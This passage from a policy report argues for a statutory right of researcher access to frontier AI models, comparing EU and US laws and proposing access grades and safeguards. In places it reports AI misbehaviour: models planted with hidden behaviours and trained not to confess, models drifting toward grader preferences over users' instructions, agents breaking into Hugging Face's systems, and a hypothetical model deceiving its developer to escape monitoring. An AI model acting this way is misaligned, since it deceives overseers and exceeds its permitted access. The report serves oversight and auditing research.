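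An academic might become one of the appointed experts, but she cannot make the Commission appoint her or take up her question. She could try to persuade the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to send the Commission a formal alert about a risk.

The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so it has had only four months to do so. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

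### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all of them, but a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

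Under the safety chapter, a signatory must have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

These evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not define what this means in practice. Its three standards are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They propose matching the first to plain queries with minimal information, the second to grey-box access with substantial information, and the third to white-box access with comprehensive information. Their scheme would help a regulator judge a developer's offer, but it isn't binding. They also report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute got less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's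 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

The code's rules for models already on the market are more useful to academics. Signatories must give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. The team studying lies could apply for access and compare the two versions to learn how the safeguards affect the model's honesty, but it would not get the model's activations.

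Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

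As written, this promise covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, as did the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But it appears among the rules on evaluators chosen by the developer, so it may not protect a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account. The developer also decides, in the first instance, how many evaluators are adequate. A rejected researcher can complain to the Commission, which may treat the rejection as a sign that the developer is breaking the Act, but the code has no procedure for reversing the decision.

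### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most serious risks from frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but they do not have to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which also accepts reports from the public.

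SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers. It also provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might help academics who run open models but would not give them access to companies' closed models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow the Californian law closely and also gives researchers no access.

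Illinois's SB 315 seems to be a similar law. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a proposed federal law groups SB 315 with the other two as "closely related". The summary says the federal law would displace such statutes on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Based on that description, these laws give a researcher who is neither hired by a developer nor licensed by a state more to read, but no right of access to a model.

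### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further in opening developers to inspection. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced it in July, and it was still a bill in early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

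The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. It would create two kinds of outside inspection.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
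| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who inspects | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Whatever records, staff and systems the work reasonably requires | The same, including for models used only inside the company |
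| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The second inspection matters more, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so verification organisations must make a judgement on which experts will often disagree.

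Under the bill, a developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to a report, and the verification organisation then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

Developers could remove material from the public reports to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or privacy, but would have to describe and justify what they removed. For verification reports, the US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seemed too broad, and the department would have 30 days to decide. Researchers would have no right to ask for a review. They also could not get the full text through a freedom of information request, because the bill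 exempts the reports and their supporting material.

Most violations would each cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A verification organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade more organisations to apply for licences, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

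The bill gives outside researchers very little. They could read the redacted reports and write to the contact that each developer must name. They could also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A verification organisation could subcontract part of an assessment to a university laboratory with special expertise, but the laboratory would take on the organisation's duties of confidentiality and would study the question the organisation set.

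The bill could also make it harder for states to impose their own requirements. Trahan's office says it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. A state law that gave academics access to models to study bioweapons risk might be invalid, because a court could treat it as a transparency rule. A law that gave them access to study discrimination would be more likely to survive, because discrimination falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

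### The White House and Amodei's proposal

The White House has a framework for reviewing frontier models but has not published it, so researchers cannot rely on it and outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it. By July 2026, the administration was already deciding which companies could use some new models, so the framework may affect who gets access even without a statute.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would make parts of today's voluntary system compulsory, and the waiting period could give evaluators time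 to work. But placing evaluators inside companies would not by itself give academics a right to pursue their own questions. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

### Would licensed auditors be enough?

American lawmakers have so far focused on inspection rather than research access, and there is a good case for that choice. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would see unredacted records and interview staff, which no legislature is likely to let every interested university do. They would also work continuously and have seven days to report new evidence that overturned one of their findings, while a researcher using Article 40 may wait months for data. Because the government would license these organisations, it could remove any that did poor work. A small number of inspectors is also easier to supervise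 than hundreds of research teams.

However, auditors work on questions that somebody else has set. The FRONTIER Act is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill could cover a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring. It probably would not cover a chatbot that told a million users small lies about their medicines, because the harm would not come from a single incident. Nobody would yet be responsible for doing the university team's study.

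The licence could narrow the work further, because each verification organisation must submit its methods for approval and can lose its licence if it departs from them in a way that seriously impairs its work. This guards against careless inspections, but it gives an inspector little reason to spend a month on an odd result that falls outside its approved methods. Independent researchers can follow up such results, and once they publish a weakness, auditors can add it to their tests.

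Developers would also choose and pay their inspectors. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on an audit's results and requires conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations, but an inspector may still hope to be hired again. The Digital Services Act has the same weakness, because designated services select their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). However, that Act also opens the services to researchers the companies did not select, so an academic can test a claim that an auditor has accepted.

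A legislature that could pass only one measure at first might sensibly start with access for auditors, since they can examine dangerous models before release and academics usually cannot. Researchers would still need access of their own, because auditors don't replace them. The EU already requires both audits and researcher access for ChatGPT's search function.

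## What should a right of access to frontier models include?

A right of access to frontier models could have three levels. Protected testing would stop developers from suing researchers, or closing their accounts, over tests done in good faith. Guaranteed queries would let researchers run large numbers of tests on a named version of a model without interference. Internal access would let vetted teams in a secure setting study a model's activations, earlier versions or usage records.

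Each grade resembles an existing law. Protected testing is closest to the US exemption for security research, plus the contract override from EU copyright law. Guaranteed queries resemble the part of Article 40 that covers public data, and internal access resembles the part that covers non-public data. No legislature has adopted this combination. Some of its terms come from published proposals, but the deadlines, quotas and division of costs are inferences from how the existing laws have worked.

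The grades of access are separate because their risks differ so much. Researchers don't need to be vetted before asking a chatbot trick questions, but they should be vetted before reading other people's messages to it.

### How much access does a study need?

The most direct evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, who simulated three kinds of audit. In each, a small neural network, or probe, served as the auditor. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe could use (access), how many queries it could make (data) and how large it was (compute). They ran every combination 64 times.

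| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Data and compute |
| Detect answers the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access, mostly to one layer |

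A model computes its answer in a series of layers, each of which produces activations. The lowest level of access covered only the answer. The next level added the raw scores or word probabilities behind the answer, and each further level added the activations of one more layer, working back from the output towards the input.

The fairness task was to measure the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, such as men and women applying for a loan. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can measure it directly.

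In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. The performance measure was the chance that the probe would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 was no better than guessing and 1 was perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the amount of data. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

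The lie detection task used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if a model with those instructions misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The score worked as in the manipulation task. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no view of the layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer. They reached 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

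That result could make a right of access easier to negotiate. If one layer provides most of the benefit, a developer could supply that layer and keep the rest private. But the benefit varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping, so a rule based on tests of one model might be wrong for the next.

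The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model changes its normal answer under pressure, probes did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral. More data often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one experiment rather than general signs of lying.

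These were also small simulated audits, and two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, so the results don't show how much computing power a team needs to study a frontier model. The experiments support matching access to the research question, but they are too narrow to justify putting a specific number in a statute.

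Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or compute. In their January proposal on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, without white-box access, evaluators may miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) even if they have all the training data. These views can both be right, because extra queries substitute well for access when a team measures fairness, but in the manipulation task they did not help a probe given only the answers.

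### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which allows only queries, is not enough for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box results depend heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks of.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability or treats groups differently, but they cannot show that it has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to prove this either.

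Experiments since then have given mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box auditors missed a loyalty planted in a model when they did not know whom it favoured.

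The largest of these tests was less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

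The best results came from three black-box techniques:

- letting the model continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- asking the model to write the user's next message (53.2%)
- prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply (51.6%)

These techniques did better than chat only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models and made little difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

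This doesn't settle the debate in favour of black-box access, because the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that often failed to use what the tools revealed. A human team might have done better with the same activations. The best black-box techniques also lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit.

"Black-box" access covers very different kinds of access. An ordinary chat account usually doesn't let researchers prefill replies or use plain text completion, and it may not allow enough queries to test thousands of varied prompts. A statutory right to query a model should include all three, because they can reveal a lot about the model without exposing its internals.

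### Terms for each grade

| | Protected testing | Guaranteed queries | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone testing in good faith | Independent researchers with a registered project | Vetted teams that can keep material secure |
| Who decides | The researcher, then an independent reviewer or a court | A regulator or an accredited university | A regulator with technical advisers |
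| Deadline | None to start; 5 working days to reverse or justify a suspension | 10 working days, after which the project counts as approved | 20 working days, plus at most 15 for objections |
| Who pays | The researcher, at the normal price | The developer, up to a quota | The developer for the secure setting; a public fund for computing |
| What researchers may publish | Everything, after warning the developer of dangerous flaws | The same, including prompts and replies | Findings and methods, minus secrets that the regulator agrees to remove |
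| Remedy for refusal | A restored account; dismissal of the lawsuit, with costs | An order with daily fines | A quick review open to both sides, then a court |

#### Protected testing

The law should define good faith by what a researcher does, as the US exemption does, so that independent researchers qualify. It should bar lawsuits over good-faith tests and override contract terms that forbid such tests. The override should apply whichever court the contract names. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* notes that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou. Few universities would want to litigate in either place.

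Account suspensions need a different rule, because a developer must be able to stop a real attacker immediately. The developer could suspend an account first, then have five working days to restore it or justify the suspension to an independent reviewer. A university could vouch for its researchers, as Longpre and colleagues proposed. The 30 business days in the EU's code of practice is a reasonable limit on how long researchers who find a dangerous flaw must normally wait before publishing.

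#### Guaranteed queries

Researchers need far more queries than a typical user. If a model tells a certain lie once in every 1,000 conversations, a team needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing versions of a model takes many more conversations. Suppose one version lies in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and its successor lies in 2. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a team needs about 23,500 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 70,500 for three versions. Meta limited its research tool to 1,000 queries a week. At that rate, the three-version comparison would take well over a year, even if each conversation needed only one query. A free quota of 100,000 conversations per project would be enough.

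The researcher also needs to know which model is answering. A developer could send her queries to a better-behaved version or add a hidden instruction to be careful. The manipulation experiment suggests that she might not notice, although a paragraph of text reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. The law should require the developer to record the version and settings used for every reply. She could also repeat some of her queries through ordinary accounts and compare the answers, much as Bekavac and Palmieri checked platforms' research tools against what users saw.

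Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access would give evaluators more than this grade does. Besides queries, it includes the model's written reasoning, earlier versions saved during training, and a version without safety training. Guaranteed query access could include the written reasoning. The other versions seem better suited to vetted teams, because they may give dangerous answers that the public version refuses to give.

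Developers should not choose which researchers get access. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator's current findings. If a regulator grants access instead, a researcher has much less to lose by criticising the developer.

#### Internal access

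Charnock and colleagues' middle level combines grey-box access with control over how the model selects words, and they think developers could clearly offer this now. Their highest level combines white-box access, including full activations, with complete internal test reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at all three levels, and longer at the highest. A regulator could approve only the items from these levels that a project needs.

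Teams may also need earlier versions of the model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covers joint work with OpenAI, reports that models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. A team could not trace that change with access to only the finished model.

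*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a good default for evaluators who work inside companies. The developer should give them any additional information they ask for, or a specific reason for refusing. In a statutory scheme, the regulator would judge whether that reason was good enough. The paper also recommends that evaluators say whether any redactions affect their conclusions, and the law could let researchers do the same.

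To vet applicants, a regulator could start with two criteria that Anthropic already applies to evaluators: expertise in assessing frontier models, and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Approval should last several years and cover more than one project.

Someone also has to pay for running the models. If the developer paid each team directly, the team might depend on the developer's goodwill. Having the regulator distribute money from a levy on all frontier developers would avoid that dependence, and it fits Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding of evaluators.

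### What would go wrong if lawmakers copied Article 40?

Article 40 is written for data that a company holds and can hand over. A model is a system that somebody has to run, so copying the article unchanged would cause several problems.

A model's activations for a given prompt don't exist until the model processes that prompt, and the developer might not save them afterwards. Goyal and colleagues obtained activations by running each conversation through the model again. Article 40 lets a platform object that it does not have access to the requested data, and a developer could truthfully say the same about activations. A law on access to models therefore needs to require the developer to run the model for researchers or let them run it themselves.

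Article 40 also requires researchers to specify their data in advance and to apply again for a second research question. That works for data such as six months of viewing histories, but researchers experimenting on a model often choose the next prompt based on the last reply. The regulator should approve a research question, a type of access and a maximum number of queries, and let the researchers choose the prompts.

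Developers also change and withdraw models. Several new models may come out before a contested Article 40 request is resolved, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the one the team wanted to study. The developer should have to preserve a named version from the day it learns of an application until the project ends, and for a period after publication so that others can repeat the work. In their January proposal, Charnock and colleagues also consider stable access to superseded models important for replication.

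The same version of a model can behave differently depending on its set-up. OpenAI points out that performance on complex tasks depends partly on the software around a model, which controls how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If an access order named only the model, a developer could comply by providing a set-up that no customer uses. The order should therefore also specify the instructions, tools, filters and settings.

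### What must come with access?

A team could have all this access and still produce a weak study. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. Besides knowing that a researcher had access, readers need to know what she tested and whether the test could have revealed the problem.

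Both the developer and the research team should provide documentation. The developer should supply the exact model version, its settings, a log of any changes during the study, and the results of relevant internal tests. Otherwise, the team might mistake the effect of a new filter for a change in the model.

The team should report its own methods and limits. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists six things a report should cover: who the auditors were, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources and access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that evaluators should explain why their measure captures what they claim and give enough context for readers to judge how widely the results apply.

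Precise claims are easier to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that developers should be able to state, for example, that a model never tried to subvert its developers' controls during internal use. One clear counterexample would disprove that claim. Finding none is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how many records the team searched and how well the team's method detects subversion.

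### An application from start to finish

Suppose the university team that studies chatbot deception notices that a model sometimes claims to have read a web page it never opened. The team wants to know whether this has become more common across the spring, summer and autumn versions. The team can test this with an experiment because the model's log of actions shows which pages it opened.

The team starts with protected testing. It runs 3,000 conversations with the autumn version through ordinary accounts and finds six false claims. In the second week, the developer's misuse filter suspends the accounts. The developer can't justify the suspension to the independent reviewer, so it restores the accounts within five working days.

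The team then registers a project for guaranteed queries and names the three versions. The developer now has to preserve the spring version, which it had planned to retire. The regulator approves the project in ten working days, and the team spends four weeks running 23,500 conversations with each version. The team keeps the tools and settings the same, and repeats some of the autumn conversations through its ordinary accounts to check for interference. The rate of false claims rises from about one per 1,000 in spring to about two per 1,000 in autumn.

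This shows that the behaviour has become more common but doesn't explain why. The autumn model may have some internal sign that it did not open the page and still output that it did, or it may have no such sign. Only the first would be a lie, but the text is the same in both cases.

To investigate, the team applies for internal access and asks for:

- the activations when each version replays the conversations with false claims, along with a matched set of honest ones
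- four versions saved during training between summer and autumn
- the number of real users who received a false claim, which the developer would calculate by running the team's program on its own logs

The developer accepts the request for activations but says the four saved versions would reveal how it trains models. After 35 working days, the longest the rules allow, the regulator grants access to two of the versions through a secure connection, without any description of the training data. The team receives only totals from the user logs, so it doesn't have to read anyone's conversations.

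The team trains a lie detector on the spring version's activations and tests it on the other two versions. It also tries the detector on a different kind of lie, because the detectors in Goyal and colleagues' experiments often failed on unfamiliar lies. The detector works well on false claims about web pages in all three versions but poorly on the new kind of lie. The team can therefore report evidence that the autumn model often represents its claim as false, but it can't conclude that a version that sets off few alarms is honest in general. The saved versions show that the increase came late in training.

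After eight weeks of this work, the team sends the developer a draft. The developer has ten working days to request redactions, and the regulator has ten more to rule on them. The developer asks to remove a detail about the model's architecture and the finding about late training. The regulator allows the team to remove only the architecture detail, because the finding reveals no specific method and matters to the conclusion. The team says in the paper that it removed a technical detail and that the removal doesn't affect the results.

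The whole project takes about 27 weeks. By then the developer may have released a newer model, but the team can run its published prompts on that model in a few days. A second university can repeat the original comparison because the developer must keep all three versions available.

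## Can outsiders be let in without exposing secrets or dangerous knowledge?

Since 2004, Britain's official statisticians have let outside researchers work on confidential records without handing the records over. AI developers could copy many of their methods. But a frontier model would attract more determined thieves than a business survey does, and some of what researchers learn about a model could help an attacker.

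### Theft and copying

Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. A rival that learned how the developer had trained the model could skip months of expensive experiments, and one that collected enough of the model's replies could train a cheaper imitation.

Researchers rarely need to take a developer's secrets away with them. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use. The table shows the main ones and the biggest gap each leaves.

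| Safeguard | How it works | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Researchers send requests while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Working out parts of the model's design from its responses |
| Least privilege | Each person sees only what the project needs | Misuse of what the project does need |
| Temporary accounts | Access switches off automatically | A leak before that date |
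| Separation of duties | No one person controls every sensitive step | Several people acting together |
| Audit trails | The system records which files people open and what they do | A leak from memory |
| Review rooms and escorts | Researchers read documents on site under supervision | A leak from memory |
| Screening and non-disclosure agreements | The developer checks people's backgrounds and can sue them for a leak | A person with a clean record who accepts the risk |

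The Office for National Statistics (ONS) combines several of these safeguards on a large scale. Its Secure Research Service began with four staff managing a secure room of standalone computers that researchers had to travel to, according to UK Data Service's *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*. By July 2026 the service had 868 current projects, ONS figures show. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* reports more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time.

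The service follows the "Five Safes", a set of checks on the people, the project, the setting, the data and the results released. *Privacy-by-Design Environments for Large-Scale Health Research and Federated Learning from Data* describes a version for health data, in which a safe setting blocks unauthorised exports of individual records and tracks what researchers do.

Trusted research environments may rarely leak data, but nobody has established a reliable rate. None of the 22 participants in the interview study *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* reported an incident serious enough to notify the authorities. Two acknowledged that procedural lapses can happen, such as a researcher asking to export data that the rules don't allow. One participant described a case in which researchers saw private addresses in a field meant for hospital names, though the addresses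 never left the facility.

The facilities were reporting on themselves, and they could count only the leaks they had noticed. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* found no systematic review that measures the risk of data leaving these environments. Its worked examples, which use synthetic data, show how machine learning outputs could accidentally carry out individual patients' records. An AI research team could face the same problem if it wanted to take away a lie detector it had trained on confidential material.

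The size of a model's weights gives them some protection. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte. If each project could export 10 megabytes of results from a secure room, 100,000 projects would have to work together to copy out the whole model. But a valuable training method may be short enough to write on one page or memorize.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. Stan reported that developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But few people have the necessary skills, and a ban would leave even fewer available. A simpler protection is to exclude training methods from research access unless a project needs them.

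A rival can already buy a model's replies as an ordinary customer and use them to imitate it, so a free quota of 100,000 conversations would add little to that risk. The larger danger is that a rival would call its copying a test and claim protection from suspension. The law could prevent this by leaving in force any term that forbids customers to use the replies to build a competing model.

Secure rooms slow researchers down. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* was written by Scottish researchers who chose a ready-made dataset because they expected it to be quicker. They could see it only in a monitored room in Edinburgh, where staff had to check their results before release. They used the room over 442 days, and several problems lengthened their projects. With a remote connection, they wouldn't have had to travel, but staff would probably still have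 had to check their results.

### Findings that help attackers

Publishing a way past a model's safeguards may help criminals who could not have found it themselves. Vetted teams may also work with versions that lack safety training, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

But attackers look for the same flaws, and a developer can't fix one it doesn't know about. Security researchers reconcile these concerns through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company first and publish after it has had time to act. The EU's code of practice, for example, limits that time to 30 business days.

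Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can fix the flaw. It helps less with a weakness that many models share, and doesn't help with information that is dangerous in itself. If a model explained how to make a pathogen deadlier, the transcript would still be dangerous after the developer fixed the model. Researchers can usually report how often a model gave such help without printing what it said. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting only evaluators with strong security see the riskiest reports.

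### The cryptography findings

A harder case arose in 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

On 16 November, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the basis of leading encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the results and the cryptographers published their review on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack fell far short of breaking current US standards. So outsiders can review a difficult result quickly, at least when they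 don't have to negotiate over whether to release it.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, and they were far more secretive about these. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

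VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause the research itself, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. But *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The joint statement does not mention a pause.

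The same sources say the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and whether to require a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or how widely they would apply. A clearance requirement that covered universities would exclude many foreign students.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself, which may not stop adversaries from finding the same mathematics. Goldwasser has an interest in the outcome because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but a law on publication could still use her distinction.

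Suppose a university team uses its guaranteed queries to test a model's skill at cryptography, and the model finds a weakness in a common cipher. If the team could publish everything after 30 business days (about six weeks), the method would become public too soon. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer.

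A right to publish would therefore need special terms for findings like this:

- A delay should apply only if publication would help someone attack a system in use or do comparable harm. The July attacks would not qualify.
- Only the dangerous details should wait. The team could announce at once that it had found a serious weakness and what users should do about it.
- The delay should last 30 business days. A regulator with independent technical advisers could renew it for fixed periods while people replaced the affected systems.
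- A government that wanted a longer delay should have to ask in writing, with reasons and an end date. The team could challenge the request before a judge, who could hear the evidence in private.
- The team should be able to continue its research in a secure setting during the delay.

The requirement for a written request matters because researchers cannot challenge a restriction they don't know about. VandeHei compares the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime.

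Too much secrecy would also suppress reassuring results. CIRG wants developers to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they made. Cryptographers can use reports of failed attacks to decide what to trust, and nobody can use those reports to attack a system.

Even a strong right to publish would not guarantee that the research could happen. Anthropic and OpenAI are tightening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards could also block the university team's prompts, so vetted teams would need to be exempt from them.

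### Other people's conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few expect university researchers to read those conversations. Removing names is not enough to protect their privacy, because a conversation that mentions a job, a town and a diagnosis may still identify the person.

However, researchers often need only a count, which they can get without reading the records. *DataSHIELD* describes software that lets researchers analyse records they cannot see. Built-in controls limit what the results can reveal, for example by withholding a table that describes too few people, so no one has to check each result by hand. The chatbot team's program for counting false claims in the developer's logs would work similarly.

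The team would still have to check the program's accuracy. If it read 400 randomly chosen conversations from those the program had flagged, it could estimate the share that really contained false claims to within about five percentage points. Estimating how many the program had missed would take a much larger sample. This would still intrude on some people's privacy, but the team would read hundreds or thousands of conversations instead of millions. It could reduce the intrusion further by asking users to volunteer their conversations, although volunteers may not be typical.

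When someone has to read users' conversations, dividing the work between teams helps protect users' identities. At Northern Ireland's statistics agency, one unit handles people's identities and another handles the rest of their records, so nobody sees both. According to *Administrative Data Research Northern Ireland (ADR NI)*, the units have separate managers, computer networks and premises. A developer could have one team remove account details and another prepare the text, but neither could reliably remove every identifying detail that users had typed.

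### People who only claim to be researchers

The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows why developers worry about who counts as a researcher. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that he presented as research. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone with equally good credentials.

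Kogan was an academic, so checking his job would not have helped. Facebook needed control over where the data went. Vetting therefore works best when combined with a secure setting, which limits what even a dishonest researcher can take.

In Northern Ireland, researchers must complete training, pass a test and sign an agreement, and an independent panel must approve each project. Most of these rules would suit internal access to AI models. But the data's owner must also write a letter of support. A law that copied this requirement would give AI developers back their veto.

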